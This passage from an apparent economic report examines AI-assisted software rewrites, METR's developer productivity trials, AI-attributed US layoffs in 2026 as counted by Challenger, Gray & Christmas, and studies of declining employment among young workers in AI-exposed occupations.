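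Toub's team replaced one component at a time while the product stayed in use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, and Engineer's Codex reports 135 releases during the rewrite.

Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them once would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Much of the saving therefore depended on GitHub trusting automated tests and a partial human review. A bank or a maker of medical devices might not accept that, and would then need more engineers for the same port.

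Companies that rely on agents also risk losing access to them. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the model Fable was unavailable because of US export controls when Sumner met Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. A company that had dismissed its engineers would have had to switch to another model or wait.

### Why a rewrite is easier than a new product

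In a rewrite, the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun also had tests that make more than a million checks, and they worked on both versions because they are written in a different language from Bun. When an agent made a mistake, a test usually failed, and the agent could try again without asking anyone how Bun should behave.

Tests can still miss behaviour that nobody thought to check. One line of Bun's old Zig code checked a result and added a file to a list, and it ran in every version of the program. The Rust line looked almost the same but ran only in the version that developers use for finding bugs. The released program therefore stopped adding the file, and automatic page reloading sometimes broke. Engineer's Codex says that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

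A new product has no old version to copy, so its makers have to decide how it should feel to use and which features it should have. Engineer's Codex points out that they often do this by trial and error. An agent can build three versions of a feature in an afternoon, but no test can show it which one customers will want.

AI can still write most of the code for a new product. OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a team that began with an empty project in August 2025 and produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. OpenAI estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. The engineers specified what they wanted, designed the environment the agents worked in, and built ways for the agents to check their own output. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Without AI, it may have needed to be much larger, but OpenAI evidently had more useful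 work for engineers as the product grew.

Line counts overstate achievements like these. Bun grew from about 535,000 to about 780,000 lines in the move to Rust, although Sumner had tried to change its behaviour as little as possible.

Engineers are still closely involved in everyday coding at the AI companies, which have the best access to the tools. Google DeepMind concluded in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

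That figure measures how often people take part, not how much time they spend. Steering a change could mean typing one sentence or spending a day on it. If the 88% took as long as they did before AI, and the other 12% were of average size, Google would save 12% of its engineers' coding time. If each of the 88% took half as long, it would save 56%. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

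OpenAI's agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, about two months' pay for the median US developer. Spending that much makes sense if it helps a very productive researcher do more, but it is an expensive way to replace an ordinary programmer.

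### METR's trials with experienced developers

The Bun and GitHub cases are successes that their companies chose to publicise. Neither had a control group, so the savings are based on the engineers' own estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken. METR's randomised trials are better evidence on ordinary work, although they are small and used older models.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can use or change. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already needed to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

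Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a strong reason to be cautious about engineers' estimates of time saved, including Sumner's and Toub's. But even with a large error, a port that took 11 days instead of a year would have saved a great deal of time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

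| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because the developers who liked AI most were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

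Measuring time had become harder too. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its data provided only very weak evidence of how much AI had sped developers up.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. Including the missing tasks might have raised these averages considerably, but the gains on tasks that did enter the trial were far smaller than those from porting Bun.

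The type of work probably explains much of the difference. Sumner could divide his port among dozens of agents and check the results automatically. A developer who fixes one bug in a familiar project has less to divide, and may know where the problem is before an agent has read the code. The models also differed, since the second trial began nine months before the Bun port.

Even the most favourable average in the table implies only a modest cut in staff. If tasks take 18% less time and the amount of work stays the same, a company needs about eight engineers where it used to need ten. It needs more than eight if the engineers also spend time in meetings or deciding what to build.

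### Programmers, developers and beginners

US statistics separate computer programmers from software developers. Programmers mostly write and test code to a given design. Developers also work out what users need and how the parts of a system should fit together. Programmers' work is therefore closer to what agents did on Bun, and developers do more of what Sumner and Toub did.

The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that employment of programmers had fallen by 27.5% in two years, while employment of software developers had fallen by only 0.3%. Some of the difference may come from job titles, since a programmer's title can change to software developer while the work stays the same.

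The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that from 2024 to 2034, programmer jobs would fall by 6% and jobs for software developers and testers would grow by 15%. There were about 121,000 programmer jobs in 2024, compared with 1.9 million for developers and testers, so the projected loss is only about 7,000 jobs and the projected gain is roughly 280,000. Programmers had a median salary of $98,670 in May 2024, about a quarter less than developers.

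The market for new jobs was much weaker than the employment totals suggest. US software job postings on the recruitment site Indeed were more than double their pre-pandemic level in early 2022, but more than a third below it by mid-2025. Software vacancies in Britain were also well below their pre-pandemic level in 2025.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses payroll data to show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. This pattern fits a hiring slowdown.

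All these employment figures date from 2025 or earlier, before agents could port a program like Bun. They show what the job market was like when the newest models arrived, so they don't measure the effect of those models.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and AI

Software hiring began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so something else must have started the decline.

The US Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero until March 2022 and had raised them above 5% by mid-2023. Software companies, especially start-ups, often pay engineers for years before a product makes a profit, and higher rates make that harder to finance. Rates have come down since September 2024, but at the end of 2025 they were still above 3.5%. The return to more normal borrowing costs may therefore have caused part of the slump.

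Technology companies had also hired too many people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, admitted in November 2022 that he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online activity to last. Over-hiring can explain why job advertisements fell from their peak and then below their old level, because a company with too many engineers may hire nobody for several years, even if it will eventually need more than it had in 2019.

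The tax explanation is less familiar. Until 2022, US companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their income in the year they spent the money. A change in the law then made them spread the deduction over five years for work in the United States and 15 years for work abroad. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States. It made no profit, but it could deduct only 10% of its spending in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000.

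Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. The old rule burdened small companies, but it can't explain much of the fall in Britain, where it affected only companies that paid US tax. It also gave employers no reason to prefer a 40-year-old developer to a 23-year-old.

AI fits the age pattern better, because it is good at the small, clearly defined tasks that companies used to give beginners. But a hiring slowdown hurts young people whatever causes it. METR's trials also weaken the case for AI as the cause. If AI saved experienced developers little or no time on ordinary tasks in 2025, it is unlikely to have made a third of hiring unnecessary by then. In early 2026, Claude Code still wrote only about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, according to METR. Including other AI tools would raise that share, and some employers may have hired less because of what they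 expected AI to do.

Interest rates and over-hiring are the most likely causes of the initial fall. AI probably contributed to the weak market for beginners by 2025, but its share is unknown. As the other causes fade, they will explain any further decline less well. In payroll figures from August 2026, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, was still 19% below that of their peers.

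### Has cheaper software raised demand?

Neither rewrite took work away from a team that would otherwise have done it. Sumner says of doing the port by hand, "We never would've done that." Without AI, he would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says a rewrite the size of GitHub's "wasn't affordable before agents". In both cases, a company took on more software work because AI made it cheaper.

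Other companies are doing the same. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify had six engineers rebuild its Shop app in 12 weeks and that X rewrote its whole website in under six months. Airbnb and Asana used AI to update old tests, a dull job that companies tend to postpone for years. Engineer's Codex argues that small improvements are now worth making too, because an engineer can make 10 to 20 of them in a week.

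Producing more software does not necessarily require more engineers. The backlog will run out, and companies postponed the projects in it because they were not very valuable. Some of the new work also reduces later work. For example, Bun's move to Rust should prevent many of the memory bugs that its engineers used to spend time fixing.

Demand for software has more room to grow than demand for the complaint letters in Hinton's example, because a company can always think of another feature and many small businesses have never been able to afford custom software. But elastic demand protects engineers' jobs only if each new project still takes much of their time. The Bun port took one engineer less than two weeks to reach a version that passed its tests, about a hundredth of the time three engineers would put in over a year. If all software work became that efficient, demand would have to grow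 about a hundredfold to keep everyone employed. The gains in METR's trials were much smaller, and a modest rise in demand would have offset them.

### Fewer computer science students

Students seem to expect fewer jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, even though total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Computer science has lost 18% of its undergraduates in two years, which implies that the first year's fall was only about 7%.

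Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Many graduate students in this field come from abroad, so visa rules may explain part of that drop. The press blamed the undergraduate decline on AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

Enrolment is weak evidence of how many engineers employers need, because students are guessing about a job market several years away. But lower enrolment will make it easier for those who do graduate to find work, and could leave employers short of experienced engineers in the 2030s if demand holds up.

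Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If AI keeps improving at the rate METR measured in 2026, it will be able to do month-long software tasks more than two years before they graduate.

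## How many layoffs in 2026 were blamed on AI?

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Because it relies on the reasons employers gave, it is weaker evidence that AI replaced workers than it looks. Several of the companies that announced the biggest cuts did not say that AI was already doing the work of the people being cut.

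### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month Challenger counts the job cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. AI has been one of the categories since 2023. Each cut goes in a single category, even if the employer gave several reasons.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sometimes has to decide whether to count a job cut under AI. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two cases from that month. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses in utilisation review (checking whether treatment is necessary) after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing them, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put those 12 jobs under "Technological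 Update (possibly AI)", which isn't part of its AI total.

The numbers also mix cuts that have happened with cuts that may happen years later, because Challenger records the announced figure immediately even when a company's plan covers several years. CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't distinguish between dismissing people and not replacing those who leave, and that it misses jobs cut in small batches. Challenger also doesn't adjust the numbers for the time of year.

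### The total for 2026

Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), released on 3 December, put total announced job cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025. Government cuts fell 92%, to 23,794, because the mass federal job cuts of 2025 were not repeated. That decline accounts for more than half of the overall drop. Excluding government, announced cuts still fell by just under a quarter.

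Employers announced 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 through November, 160% more than the 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the same figures. Challenger has linked 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, about two-thirds of them in 2026.

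AI's share of all announced cuts was 21%, partly because the total was much smaller than in 2025. The same number of AI cuts would have been 12% of the 2025 total.

### A few large announcements

The monthly figures are very uneven:

| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed job cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January | About 7,600 | 7% |
| February | About 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
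| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The January figure is 7% of that month's total, and the February and September figures come from subtracting the other months from Challenger's running totals.

Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May, the highest monthly figure since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month. By October the monthly figure had fallen by 97%. AI-attributed cuts fell by two-thirds from September to October even though total cuts rose slightly, so the generally low level of layoffs that autumn doesn't explain the drop.

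The monthly number of layoffs blamed on AI seems to depend mostly on when a few big companies make announcements. May and November together account for 42% of the year's total. The number fell 97% from May to October, even though METR's tests suggest that AI improved quickly during 2026. If employers were steadily replacing people as the technology got better, the number would rise more smoothly.

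The same thing happened in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) recorded 31,039 job cuts attributed to AI in that month, nearly two-thirds of the AI total for the first ten months. The firm's *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 142 for December 2025. The apparent trend therefore depends on which months are compared, with a steep fall from October 2025 to October 2026 but a steep rise from December 2025 to November 2026.

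*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), last updated in October 2026, counts more than 170,000 affected employees in 2026, while Challenger had counted about 120,000 by the end of September. The list draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports, and is less reliable than Challenger, but the gap shows how much the total depends on deciding which cuts to blame on AI.

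### AI cuts compared with all US layoffs

Employers announced an average of about 13,000 AI-attributed job cuts a month in 2026. The government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey typically recorded around 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2025. If layoffs continued at that rate, AI-attributed cuts would be about 0.8% of the total on average, and a little over 2% in May, when they hit a record. The average share would reach 1% only if total layoffs fell to about 1.3 million a month.

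AI-attributed cuts were also small compared with new claims for unemployment benefits. New claims fell to 181,000 in one week in late 2026, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). AI-attributed cuts averaged about 3,000 a week, or 1.6% of that number. Neither comparison is exact, because some announced cuts take years to carry out and not everyone who loses a job claims benefits.

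Challenger counts about 63,000 job cuts a month for all reasons, less than 4% of the layoffs in the government survey. Companies don't announce most layoffs. The 21% share therefore shouldn't be applied to all US layoffs, which would imply that AI causes more than 350,000 a month. Many of those layoffs are in restaurants, shops and construction, where AI does little of the work. But AI could also be behind some layoffs at smaller companies that Challenger doesn't count.

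### Block, Amazon and Atlassian

Block, Snap and Atlassian were among the technology companies that announced large AI-related cuts in 2026, according to 中财网's Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

In February, Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, said the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. The cuts were immediate rather than spread over years. Dorsey said that the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed how a company could work.

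Dorsey described a new way of working but didn't list tasks that AI had taken over. Block had also grown very quickly during the pandemic, from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and even after the cut it would have about 50% more employees than it had then. AI and overhiring could both explain the cut, since a company with too many employees has more to gain from tools that let it manage with fewer. That makes the size of the cut a poor measure of how much work AI was doing.

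Amazon is a weaker example, although it often appears in stories about AI layoffs. It announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed it in the October wave of layoffs, when cost-cutting and AI were the two most common reasons for cuts across all employers. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the October cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now at least", and blamed culture and too many layers of management. A few months earlier, he had told staff that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years.

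Challenger can't have put Amazon's January cuts under AI, because it recorded only about 7,600 AI cuts from all employers that month.

Atlassian, an Australian-American software company, said in March that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, to fund investment in AI and in sales to large companies. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said its approach was not to replace people with AI, but acknowledged that AI changed the skills the company needed and the number of jobs in some areas.

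Atlassian's explanation suggests that a company may also lay off staff because it needs their salaries to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. CBS News (2026) reports that some technology firms say they are moving spending from labour to AI. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI was replacing the money for those roles, even if it wasn't replacing the jobs themselves. These people have lost their jobs because of AI, but this doesn't show that AI can do their work. The company may need to hire again if the investment disappoints.

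### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

Until November, most AI-attributed job cuts were in technology. In November, technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts of any kind, so at least 14,000 of the month's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, must have come from other industries. Andy Challenger pointed to consumer goods makers and insurers, which were linking AI and automation to long-term plans.

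Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers and Gillette razors, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. These employees make its products and get them to shops. The company named AI as one of several reasons. Many of the jobs are physical, so other kinds of automation may matter as much as the language models behind most of the progress described so far.

Challenger's release doesn't give the number of job cuts it recorded for Procter & Gamble, but other figures suggest it was large. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) gives a lower figure of 7,000 planned reductions. Procter & Gamble said in June 2025 that it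 would cut 7,000 office jobs, so Puri may be describing that older plan.

If Challenger attributed all the plan's cuts to AI, they would make up a third of November's AI cuts at the lower figure and up to three-quarters at the higher one. Hardly any of those jobs could have been eliminated by the end of November. Even 15,000 cuts would come to about 300 a month if spread evenly until the end of 2030.

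Allstate, an insurer based in Illinois, also cited AI as a factor in its job cuts. 中财网 describes an AI efficiency programme and plans to shrink the workforce. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis. Insurance involves a lot of routine office work, such as processing claims, so AI is more likely to replace people there than in a nappy factory. However, AI was only one of the factors Allstate cited, and planned cuts don't show that the software already works well enough to replace people.

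### Why employers may exaggerate

A company that cuts jobs because its sales are weak can make the cuts sound like good news to investors by saying that AI lets it do the same work with fewer people, which suggests higher future profits. Block's share price jumped after Dorsey's announcement. 24/7 Wall St. told shareholders in companies like Procter & Gamble and Allstate that AI had become "a margin lever", meaning a way to raise the profit on each sale.

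Andy Challenger said in August that companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it", which he said can win over investors but push away current and future employees. Some of the 160% increase may therefore come from companies being more willing to mention AI.

Challenger's categories support this. In 2025 it put 20,219 cuts under "possibly AI" because companies had blamed new technology without clearly saying it was AI. In the first eight months of 2026, the only cuts in that category were the 12 Montefiore nurses. Adding the uncertain cuts to the AI total for 2025 gives about 75,000. AI cuts in 2026 were about 90% higher than that, compared with 160% higher when the uncertain cuts are left out.

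Layoffs in the technology industry are another reason for doubt. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts through November, only 16%, or about 25,000, more than a year earlier, while AI-attributed cuts in all industries rose by about 88,000. Most of the AI-attributed cuts before November were in technology, so companies there were probably blaming AI for many cuts that they would once have explained as restructuring or cost-cutting. The new explanation may still be true, because AI was better in 2026 and companies had more reason to restructure around it.

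Employers faced other pressures too. The Iran war had raised energy costs, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years (李, 2026, *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*). In November, employers blamed market and economic conditions for 25,107 cuts, more than they blamed on AI. A company might cut staff because of higher costs and mention AI only because it was introducing it at the same time.

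An employer can sincerely blame AI for layoffs and still be wrong. Commonwealth Bank believed that its voice bot had made 45 jobs unnecessary, but within weeks it had to reverse its decision to cut them.

### Why employers may say too little

Challenger's count can also understate AI's effect. An employer may not mention AI for fear of upsetting staff, customers or a union. At Montefiore, agreeing with the union that AI had replaced the nurses would have required managers to meet union leaders under a new contract. The hospital therefore had a reason to dispute the union's account, though the union also had a reason to press it.

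Health care companies announced 45,082 cuts through November. As of July, Challenger had attributed only one health care cut to AI, the loss of 39 jobs at a California telehealth company in October 2025. AI has probably replaced few people in health care, but the Montefiore case shows that the count can also be low because employers don't say clearly what their software does.

The larger gap in Challenger's count is that it omits jobs lost through hiring slowdowns, which involve no layoffs to announce. Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left, and Salesforce left some support jobs unfilled.

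### Checking the reasons against other evidence

To check an employer's stated reason for layoffs, a researcher would need the same workplace evidence as for any other claim that AI replaced workers. They would also need the company's sales figures and data on any hiring elsewhere for the same work. Block, Atlassian and Procter & Gamble did not give that information when they announced their cuts. Klarna came closer with its chatbot figures, but those also came from the company.

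Broader data don't support the idea that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, said of this idea that "we are not seeing that in the labor data", in response to the AI figures through July in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That is a good reason to reject the most dramatic readings of Challenger's count. But 13,000 job cuts a month could easily go unnoticed in national data, so those data can't show whether individual employers are telling the truth when they blame AI.

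中财网 mentions studies finding that large companies that adopted AI had relatively high layoff rates. These studies would be better evidence than a press release because they compare what different companies did, but they don't prove that AI caused the layoffs. Large technology companies were among the first to adopt AI, and many had also hired too many people during the pandemic. A convincing study would have to compare companies that had grown at similar rates before some of them adopted AI.

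Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully when explaining layoffs as governments begin to regulate AI, which would make AI's effect on jobs even harder to track. If he is right, the number of job cuts attributed to AI could fall in 2027 even if employers replace more people with it.

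## Did AI reduce employment in 2026?

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs during the month, almost no change in a country with about 164 million workers. AI has not caused mass unemployment. But some people could have lost their jobs because of AI, or not been hired, while employment grew elsewhere.

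Economists study AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could hardly affect. They have found little sign of mass layoffs, but they disagree about whether AI has led employers to hire fewer young people.

### Why low unemployment doesn't settle the question

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work. It shrank by about a million over the year:

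| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian population aged 16 and over | 274.6 million | 275.8 million | +1.2 million |
| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million | −1.0 million |
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million | −0.1 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | −0.9 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5 points |

Unemployment therefore fell without any rise in the number of people with jobs. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed the same as a year earlier, and no more of them had found jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.0%.

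AI is unlikely to be the main reason that the labour force shrank. The population is ageing, and with net immigration near zero, few people arrive to replace those who retire. The bureau reports little net change since January in the share of adults in the labour force, so most of the fall had happened by then. It counted only 328,000 people who had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them. However, that count excludes students who stay at university because office jobs are scarce, and they also leave the labour force.

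Slow job growth is also hard to interpret, because a country with fewer new workers needs fewer new jobs. Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, and health care accounted for almost half of that. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes economists who drew opposite conclusions from the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong" and said that few idle people were left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which supports Long's view, because employers competing for scarce workers would probably have had to offer more.

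Two figures in the bureau's release are evidence against mass layoffs in office work. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, although graduates do much of the work that AI is best at. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000, which suggests that fewer people were losing jobs. But the graduate figure leaves out those under 25, who are the most likely to be looking for a first office job.

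The totals also combine any jobs lost to AI with jobs that AI created. Manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and Rainey credits investment in AI for helping the industry grow. Financial companies, which employ many office workers, have lost 129,000 since May 2025.

### Comparing exposed occupations with others

A better test is to compare the change in employment in exposed occupations with the change in others. Suppose 1,000 young people worked in exposed occupations in November 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed ones. By June 2026, the first group has shrunk by 11%, to 890, and the second has grown by 10%, to 1,100. If the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, they would also have 1,100 workers. They have 210, or 19%, fewer than that.

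In general, if employment grows by g₁ in the exposed occupations and g₂ in the others, the gap is:

gap = 1 − (1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂)

The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or slower population growth. The 11% and 10% come from the Stanford study described below. Only 110 of the 210 missing jobs existed in 2022, so much of a 19% gap can come from growth in the less exposed occupations.

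The comparison can mislead in several ways. Something other than AI, such as higher interest rates, may have affected the exposed occupations more. Employment trends in the two groups may also have been diverging before AI could have had any effect. And researchers usually measure exposure by what AI could do, which may not match what employers use it for.

Workers who switch groups also distort the result, because they widen the gap between the groups without reducing total employment. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each have 1,000 workers. AI then eliminates 100 of the exposed jobs, and 50 of the people who would have held them work in less exposed occupations instead. The exposed group, with 900 workers, is now 14% smaller than the other, with 1,050, but total employment has fallen by only 2.5%, from 2,000 to 1,950.

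### The 19% gap among young workers

The most influential study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper that in 2025 reported a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises a revision of that paper with data up to June 2026.

The researchers used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for US employers. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, using ratings made with GPT-4, and divided the ranking into fifths.

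Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three, which accounts for the 19% gap. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months. The earlier figure of 16% came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.

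Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. If companies had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, that rate should have risen.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Using AI as a helper was not linked to job losses among young workers, and it was associated with slightly faster employment growth for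 workers in their forties.

The researchers think AI is good at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but not tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people did worse in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and experienced workers did better in those that depend on tacit knowledge. Both patterns fit the explanation, but the one for young people is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

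Differences between states are weaker evidence that AI reduced employment. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states where people use it least. But the states with the most use probably include some with many technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

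### How many jobs does the gap represent?

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap and none of the missing workers found other jobs, total employment in the sample would be only about 1% lower. A change of that size over three and a half years could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

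Most of the young workers missing from the exposed occupations probably found other work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. That was still a bad result for the young, since employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

Annual figures come closer to showing what happened in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports results from a dashboard that Stanford and ADP update monthly. In the year to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8% in occupations highly exposed to AI and grew by 2% in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment fell by only 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 0.1% in the least exposed.

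The decline among young workers had averaged more than 4% a year since April 2024, so it was not speeding up in early 2026, even though AI was improving quickly. This could be because employers are slow to act on new AI abilities, or because AI was not the main cause of the decline.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the 19% gap. They describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators" and tested several other explanations. To do so, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018. These are the results for workers aged 22 to 25:

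| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

#### Interest rates

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, call the AI explanation "flawed" and consider interest rates the more likely cause. US interest rates began to rise eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

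Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points. Construction work is among the occupations hurt most by rising rates, and it has little exposure to AI. If interest rates were the main cause, the less exposed occupations should have done worse, but they did better. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

This reply is convincing for the whole economy but less so for companies that depend on investors. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. It may understate the effect of higher rates on software start-ups. The Federal Reserve also raised rates again in September 2026, which will make data from the rest of the year harder to interpret.

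#### Pandemic over-hiring and an earlier decline

Among young workers, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. Critics can therefore argue that the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT and has simply continued.

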